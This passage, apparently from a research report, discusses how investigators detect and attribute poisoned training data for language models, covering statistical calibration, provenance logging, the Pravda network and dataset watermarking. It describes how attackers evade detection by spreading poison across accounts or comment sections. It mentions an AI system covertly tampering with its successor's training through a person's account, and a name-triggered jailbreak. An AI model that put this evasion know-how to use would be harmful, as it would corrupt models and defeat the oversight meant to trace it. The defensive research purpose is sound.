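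A lab can easily undercount its tests. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) shows that matching a cut wire to a tool involves many comparisons even when the examiner reports only one conclusion. Amram advises auditors to try several wordings of each hypothesis. With four wordings and two base models, checking 1,000 firms takes 8,000 tests, and at a 1% error rate the expected number of false matches rises from 10 to 80. The lab should count every test it ran, including those it discarded.

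The false-alarm rate also needs evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that anyone who accuses a developer of using their data must show that the test rarely flags innocent developers. Measuring this directly would mean training new large models without the data, which is prohibitively expensive. The lab's task is easier because it only needs to score clean answers, but it needs many of them. If it sees no false alarms in $n$ clean groups, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 clean groups. With 10,000 clean answers in groups of 100, the lab could show only that the rate is below about 3%, even with no false alarms.

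### Turning a score into odds

So far, the lab has used its scores only to rank texts or cross a threshold. To combine them with other evidence it needs odds. Amram checked whether the base model's scores convert into odds by fitting the same kind of curve as for the real prompts,

$$P(A \mid \Lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\Lambda + b)}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the score, $A$ is the first hypothesis, and both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. A calibrated score, one that can be read directly as evidence, has a slope $a$ of 1 and an offset $b$ of 0.

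For single texts, the base model's slopes ran from 0.11 to 0.75 and were typically around 0.3. With a slope of 0.3 and no offset, a score of 10 should be read as 3, which means odds of 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. For sums of 30 answers, some offsets were also large. In the comparison of secret harm with no hidden prompt, the slope was 0.19 and the offset was −2.13. A total of 10 then means odds of about 0.8 to 1 for secret harm, which slightly favours no hidden prompt, instead of 22,000 to 1. The ranking is still good, with an AUC of 0.94, but the scores are spread about twice as widely as they should be for the distance between their averages, so large values occur too often by chance.

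The lab can correct this if it has access to the model that wrote the answers. It gives the model each suspected prompt in turn, collects answers, scores them with the base model and fits $a$ and $b$. Amram tested this by fitting on half of the questions and measuring log-loss on the other half. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right hypothesis, and always answering 50% gives 0.693. For 30 answers about secret harm, the raw scores had a log-loss of 2.115, far worse than always answering 50%. The correction reduced it to 0.349, close to the best possible 0.298. Corrected sums tended to understate the evidence slightly, which is safer than overstating it.

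A correction fitted on different data doesn't work. When Amram fitted it on answers from the other model family, the slopes on the test answers ranged from 0.1 to 8. A correction fitted on owl and eagle number lists gave a log-loss of 0.90 for secret harm, again worse than an uninformed guess. The lab therefore needs samples from the supplier's own model under each hypothesis. Even those may mislead if the model got its preference from training rather than a prompt, because prompting it may not reproduce the hidden behaviour.

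Forensic linguists have the same difficulty with human authors. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, note that existing methods need a separate calibration step using labelled texts that resemble the case, which can be hard to find for something like a threatening letter. They propose two corrections that need no labelled texts. Both shrink the scores of long or repetitive documents, because those scores tend to overstate the evidence. Across 15 collections of texts, the better correction beat ordinary calibration in about 45% of tests and was often close behind in the rest. Nobody has tried it on scores for hidden prompts, but it suggests the lab should at least remove near-duplicate answers before adding up their scores.

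### Grouping texts before scoring them

The lab can avoid much of the cost of dilution if it knows which texts belong together. Suppliers, accounts, upload dates and web domains can all define groups. Suppose that the supplier's 10,000 answers came from 100 freelance writers' accounts with 100 answers each, and that 100 answers in total are poisoned. Pooling everything gives a separation of only 0.43. If the lab tests each account separately and allows a 1% chance of any false alarm, the result depends on how the attacker spread the poison:

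| Where the 100 poisoned answers are | Separation in an affected account | Chance of flagging that account |
|---|---|---|
| All in one account | 4.32 | 73% |
| 50 in each of two accounts | 2.16 | 6% |
| 10 in each of ten accounts | 0.43 | 0.05% |
| One in every account | 0.04 | 0.01% |

Splitting the poison between just two accounts defeats the test most of the time. However, the attacker needs access to a second account, and the lab could respond by collecting more answers from each account.

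A theoretical result shows the same contrast. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider data that arrives in batches of $k$ samples, one batch per source, where a small share $\epsilon$ of the sources is malicious. The task is to learn how honest sources behave, for instance which word people mean when they mistype another. They prove that the best achievable error is of the order of

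$$\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\eta$ is the largest amount by which an honest source may differ from the others. If the attacker controls whole sources, batches of 100 reduce the damage tenfold compared with single samples. If the attacker instead slips a little poison into every batch, the poison becomes part of $\eta$, which larger batches don't reduce.

An attacker can spread text on the web without owning any sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied poison posted as comments on other people's pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying these three rates gives an inclusion rate of 0.13%. At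 that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a corpus, which could be done with automated commenting. When they trained models on comments that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Boeing or Airbus, the models shifted towards the favoured one.

Grouping by domain could then mix the poisoned comments, which average under 40 words, with each site's own innocent pages. Even if a site did score high, its owner might have had nothing to do with the attack. Grouping by commenters' usernames or posting times might work better, if the lab kept the original pages as well as the extracted text.

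The lab could also try to rebuild the groups by looking for accounts with suspiciously similar writing, but 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs, so a 1% error rate would produce about 5,000 false links. It would do better to choose a few groupings before seeing any scores, and to prefer those that are hard for an attacker to multiply, such as accounts with a verified identity rather than accounts that anyone can open with an email address.

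## From a matching prompt to a responsible party

Suppose the lab has a prompt that favours Company A and fits the supplier's 10,000 answers better than any other it has tried, with enough text to rule out chance. The lab can now describe the instruction behind the answers fairly well, but it still can't tell who gave that instruction, or whether anyone did.

### Who might be behind it

At least five explanations remain, and each predicts different records outside the text:

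| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Company A arranged it | Payments or messages from Company A to whoever wrote the prompt |
| An admirer acted alone, such as an employee of the supplier who owns shares in Company A | That employee's account in the upload log, and no contact with Company A |
| A rival is framing Company A | Payments, messages or logins that lead to the rival |
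| The supplier used a biased model without knowing it | Harmless prompts in the supplier's logs, and a model that still favours Company A when others run it with those prompts |
| An AI system acted on its own | An activity log in which the system adds the instruction without a request from anyone |

The supplier might also have forgotten to remove an advertising instruction from an earlier job. If so, its records of that job should contain the same prompt.

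If the supplier's model was biased, investigators have to find out who biased it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to later models through the training data it writes. The principal would then be whoever tampered with the supplier's model, and the supplier would be another victim.

They also consider an AI system that tampers with the training of its own successor. Such a system could be hard to identify from ordinary logs, because an AI agent often works through a person's account, and an upload log would then point to that person. To tell the two apart, investigators would need a separate record of what the agent did and what its user asked for.

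### Why a better score doesn't help

The rule that Mosteller and Wallace used for the *Federalist* papers shows what the text can contribute. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that Company A is responsible and $H_2$ that a rival is. Let $T$ be the text and $R$ the other records. Then

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid T, R)}{P(H_2 \mid T, R)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(T \mid H_1)}{P(T \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H_1, T)}{P(R \mid H_2, T)}.$$

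If both parties would have run the same prompt on the same model, the answers are equally probable under both hypotheses. The middle fraction is then exactly 1, no matter how many answers there are or how well they fit the prompt.

Suppose the lab initially thinks Company A is twice as likely as the rival to be responsible. After 10,000 matching answers, the odds are still 2 to 1, and more answers would not change them. If the lab then learns from a login record that the upload came from the rival's office network, and judges this 30 times as likely if the rival was responsible, the odds become 15 to 1 for the rival.

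Two parties might word their prompts differently. A marketing department might use the company's slogans, while a shareholder might not. But to tell them apart by wording, the lab would need to know how each suspect writes prompts, and paraphrases of one prompt leave similar traces in the text. A rival who wanted to frame Company A would also try to write what Company A would have written.

Asking who benefits is no more reliable. Graf and colleagues wrote their test comments to favour Citroën, Boeing and Pfizer. Anyone who found those comments without the paper and asked only whom they favoured would have suspected the three companies rather than the researchers.

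### Poison that somebody wants the lab to find

A rival could frame Company A by having a model write answers under a prompt that favours Company A, slipping them into the delivery and waiting for the lab to notice. Every text score would be genuine, and the lab would be right about the poisoning, the influence and the prompt but wrong about who was responsible.

An easier fraud starts from a delivery that already exists. The forger runs a prompt search on the answers, as Hu and colleagues did with number lists, and passes off the result as a leaked file. Recovered prompts can fit well, so the forgery could look convincing. But if the lab has the generating model and the attacker didn't filter the answers, the lab can run its own search and compare the results. A leaked prompt is suspect if it fits the answers worse than the one the lab finds. This check can't expose a rival who actually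 used the prompt to write the answers.

How the evidence reached the lab may also help show whether Company A is being framed. An attacker who wants the poison to work needs it to stay hidden at least until the model has trained on it, while someone framing Company A needs the lab to find it. An anonymous tip, a prompt file that openly names Company A, and poison that is easier to detect than it had to be all fit framing somewhat better. They also fit a careless attacker or an honest whistleblower, so the lab shouldn't give them much weight.

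### Evidence from outside the text

People who investigate propaganda campaigns have the same problem, because many accounts may repeat the same words. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence includes internet addresses, domain registrations and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how a campaign operates, such as when it posts. Contextual evidence concerns the message, including who benefits from it, and depends more on interpretation. According to the paper, financial records are often the strongest evidence but also the hardest to get, because banks and payment companies seldom open them to anyone but the police.

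For the supplier's answers, the upload log is a good place to start. It records which account added each file and when, although somebody may have stolen the password. The supplier's access logs might show whether the account's owner was at work or whether the login came from an unfamiliar network.

If the supplier used a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider may still have the requests. The provider could search them for the exact wording of the delivered answers and read the accompanying system prompts. A match would provide a record of the prompt, tied to a paying account, instead of a statistical estimate. The provider also has less reason than the supplier to alter the record.

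The recorded prompt would narrow the list of explanations. If it contains a line about Company A, a version history or a seized laptop might show who added it. If it contains only instructions to be polite and helpful, the lab can run the same version of the model with the same prompt. New answers that favor Company A would suggest that the model was biased before the supplier used it.

Text scores become useful again here because they can expose a false record of how the text was produced, although they can't show who planted it. Suppose the supplier hands over a log with a harmless prompt, but the answers fit a prompt to favour Company A much better. Then either the log is incomplete or the model favours Company A without being prompted to, and running the model should show which.

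A digital signature protects the files. The supplier computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a key that only the supplier holds. Neither side can then swap the files and blame the other. A signature doesn't show how the text got into the files before the supplier signed them. To cover that stage, the supplier could hash its prompts and logs every day and deposit the hashes with an outsider. The outsider would learn nothing about the prompts, but the supplier couldn't change the prompts or logs later without being detected.

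An investigation may end before it reaches a person. Smith and colleagues distinguish attributions that identify only a territory, those that identify an organisation, those that tie the organisation to a government, and those that name the individuals and the authority they worked under. For the lab, the equivalents might be:

- somebody with access to the supplier's systems
- a member of the supplier's staff
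- the supplier, working for Company A
- a named employee, acting on Company A's orders

The lab could be almost certain of the first and only suspect the last, so it should give its confidence in each separately. Smith and colleagues point to a British government scale for this, on which "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. They also advise investigators to consider whether naming someone is proportionate, and what lawsuits or reprisals might follow.

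### What developers are advised to keep

Nobody can collect these records later if the supplier and the lab never made them. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record the web address and collection time of text from the web, and which model wrote each sample of model-generated text. They also recommend logging every filter and change applied to a dataset, storing the data on systems that don't allow overwriting, and requiring several people to approve any modification. For data from outside companies, they suggest a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who has handled the data. They add that suppliers still need better ways to prove to buyers that their data is sound.

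Their advice on model-written text covers the model but not its system prompt. In the lab's case, the model's name alone wouldn't distinguish a deliberate attack from a biased model, so the supplier should also record the prompt and the account that ran it.

They pay particular attention to insiders. Senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. A log that an executive can edit is poor evidence of what that executive did, which is one reason to store copies elsewhere.

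Forethought likewise recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. In January 2026 its author suspected that the leading companies only audited their finished models, but thought it more likely than not that they would track their data by the time poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because capable AI systems would have made the engineering easier.

Putting these recommendations into practice takes much more detail. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework with concrete guidance on protecting AI systems from tampering, comparable to the research organisation RAND's guidance on protecting model weights from theft. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary frameworks. A lab that buys data can ask for prompts, logs and signatures in the contract without waiting for a standard.

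### Private deliveries and public pages

An investigator starts with far fewer suspects when the poisoned text came from a private source than when it came from the web. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. The lab can list the people who had that access. An attacker needs no permission to post text on the web, but can't control whether a developer will collect it.

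Web text does come with one useful record, its address, so anyone with a web corpus that includes addresses can trace a text to a website in seconds. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles that researchers extracted from FineWeb, a family of cleaned web corpora, by matching each page's domain against a list of state outlets.

The owner of a website may not have written the poisoned text on it, since outsiders' comments can also reach training corpora. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to catch newly added comments. An investigator could use the same comparison to learn roughly when a comment appeared. The site's owner might then be able to trace it to an account or internet address, if the logs still exist.

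### The Pravda network

In one large case, investigators named a company as the source of web text that ended up in training data. The text comes from the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian news in many languages. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, mapped 193 of the sites.

VIGINUM began with a site aimed at France and found four sister sites for other Western audiences. All five had the same internet address on a server in Russia, the same page structure and the same outgoing links, and four had the same registration date. They also shared a browser icon with 41 sites aimed at towns in Ukraine. Those sites used addresses in a narrow range, so VIGINUM tried all 255 addresses in that range and found the French site at one of them. It concluded with high confidence that both groups of sites belonged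 to one infrastructure.

In a follow-up the same month, VIGINUM (2024) reported that TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea, had played a major role in creating and running the sites, and named the company's founder. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, confirmed the link in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). Archived copies of two early sites displayed TigerWeb's logo. In a customer review, someone writing in the name of one of the sites also said they had ordered a news aggregator for Crimea.

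Comparing writing styles would have pointed to the text's original writers rather than the people who placed it on the network, because the sites only copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local institutions. VIGINUM did take apparent translation errors as a sign that a Russian speaker was involved, though that is much less specific than a company's name. One article, for example, called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column", which looks like a machine translation from Russian.

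The text did reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the network in Common Crawl, and got a major open-weights model to reproduce some state-linked content from the crawl nearly word for word. Near-verbatim output is good evidence that a model has seen a text, but when the text is a copied article, it doesn't show whether the model learned it from a Pravda site or from the news agency that published it first.

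It is less certain that the operators meant to influence AI models. The oldest sites date from 2013, long before today's chatbots, and VIGINUM's first report describes a campaign aimed at readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites later investigations that concluded the network's main aim was apparently to flood training data, with over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The traffic figures make this plausible. The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023 but had only about 154,000 visits in total that November. Low readership could also mean that the campaign failed to find an audience.

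The evidence is therefore stronger on who built and ran the sites than on who paid for them or why. That may be enough for a developer. The team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and needed only a list of sites to do it. A lawsuit or a criminal charge would require much more than that.

### When the people responsible come forward

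Some people announce that they have planted text, though this doesn't always identify them. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports on a campaign that offers website owners faulty code to hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies, but the report doesn't name them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. If a false claim from such a group turned up in a model, an investigator would know roughly where it came from but would still have thousands of possible authors.

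A public claim may also be wrong about how the text reached the model. In the DeepSeek case, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) inferred the poisoning from the model's behaviour, without checking the training data. The model had no internet connection, yet a prompt that mentioned Pliny by name got it past its guardrails, which suggests that it had learned from Pliny's public repository. When Pliny later got a Qwen model to produce obscene lyrics, some observers again called it data poisoning, but a security researcher told The Stack that the model had found the text through live search. Investigators have to establish that a model trained on the text before they ask who poisoned it.

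### Proving it with a planted secret

A data owner who prepares in advance can show very convincingly that a model was trained on their data. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), the owner hides a mark in a dataset before publishing it and later tests whether somebody's model has learned the mark.

The owner first draws a secret prompt and a secret response at random from the model's vocabulary. Putting this pair straight into the dataset would work, but a developer could stop the model from repeating its training text. The owner therefore writes other texts that have almost the same effect on training. If $L_s$ is the loss on the secret response and $L_p$ the loss on a planted text, the owner adjusts the planted text to maximise

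$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_s,\ \nabla_\theta L_p\big),$$

the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two would push the model's weights. A model that trains on enough of these texts learns to answer the secret prompt with the secret response, although neither appears in the data.

To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's $\ell$ most likely tokens at each step of the response. Because the owner drew the response at random, a model that never saw the data has a chance of exactly $\ell/V$ of including the right token, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the response has $n$ tokens and the model gets $T$ of them right, the p-value, the chance of doing at least this well by luck, is

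$$p = \sum_{k=T}^{n} \binom{n}{k} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{k} \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Bouaziz and colleagues used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and, in their main test, four secrets with five-token responses. A response token counts as correct if it is among the model's 20 most likely tokens at that step, so a model that never saw the data has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of getting each one right. Getting 17 of the 20 response tokens right would give a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-55}$. They reported $1.09 \times 10^{-55}$ for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, although the planted texts made up less than 0.005% of its training tokens.

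The lab needed thousands of clean answers to estimate how often its score would flag innocent text, but the owner of a marked dataset doesn't need clean models for comparison, because the random draw fixes the false-alarm rate. Even after testing 1,000 models, the owner could multiply the p-value by 1,000 to correct for the number of tests and still have overwhelming evidence.

This evidence shows that the model learned from the marked texts. It convinces the owner, who knows that the secret was random. A court or the developer would also need proof that the owner chose the secret before seeing the model. Otherwise, the owner could enter any random prompt into the finished model, record its most likely replies and present them as the secret. Publishing a hash of the secret along with the dataset would rule this out.

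The test doesn't show how the developer got the texts. Someone else might have copied them into another dataset, perhaps to get the developer accused of theft. The owner also has to know how the developer's model splits text into tokens, and can't mark data that is already public. The planted texts are mostly gibberish, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality.

The method identifies the party that planted the texts only if that party comes forward with the secret. Someone who wanted credit for poisoning a model could use it the same way. Whoever planted the preference for Company A has no reason to leave such a mark and would be safer deleting the prompt.
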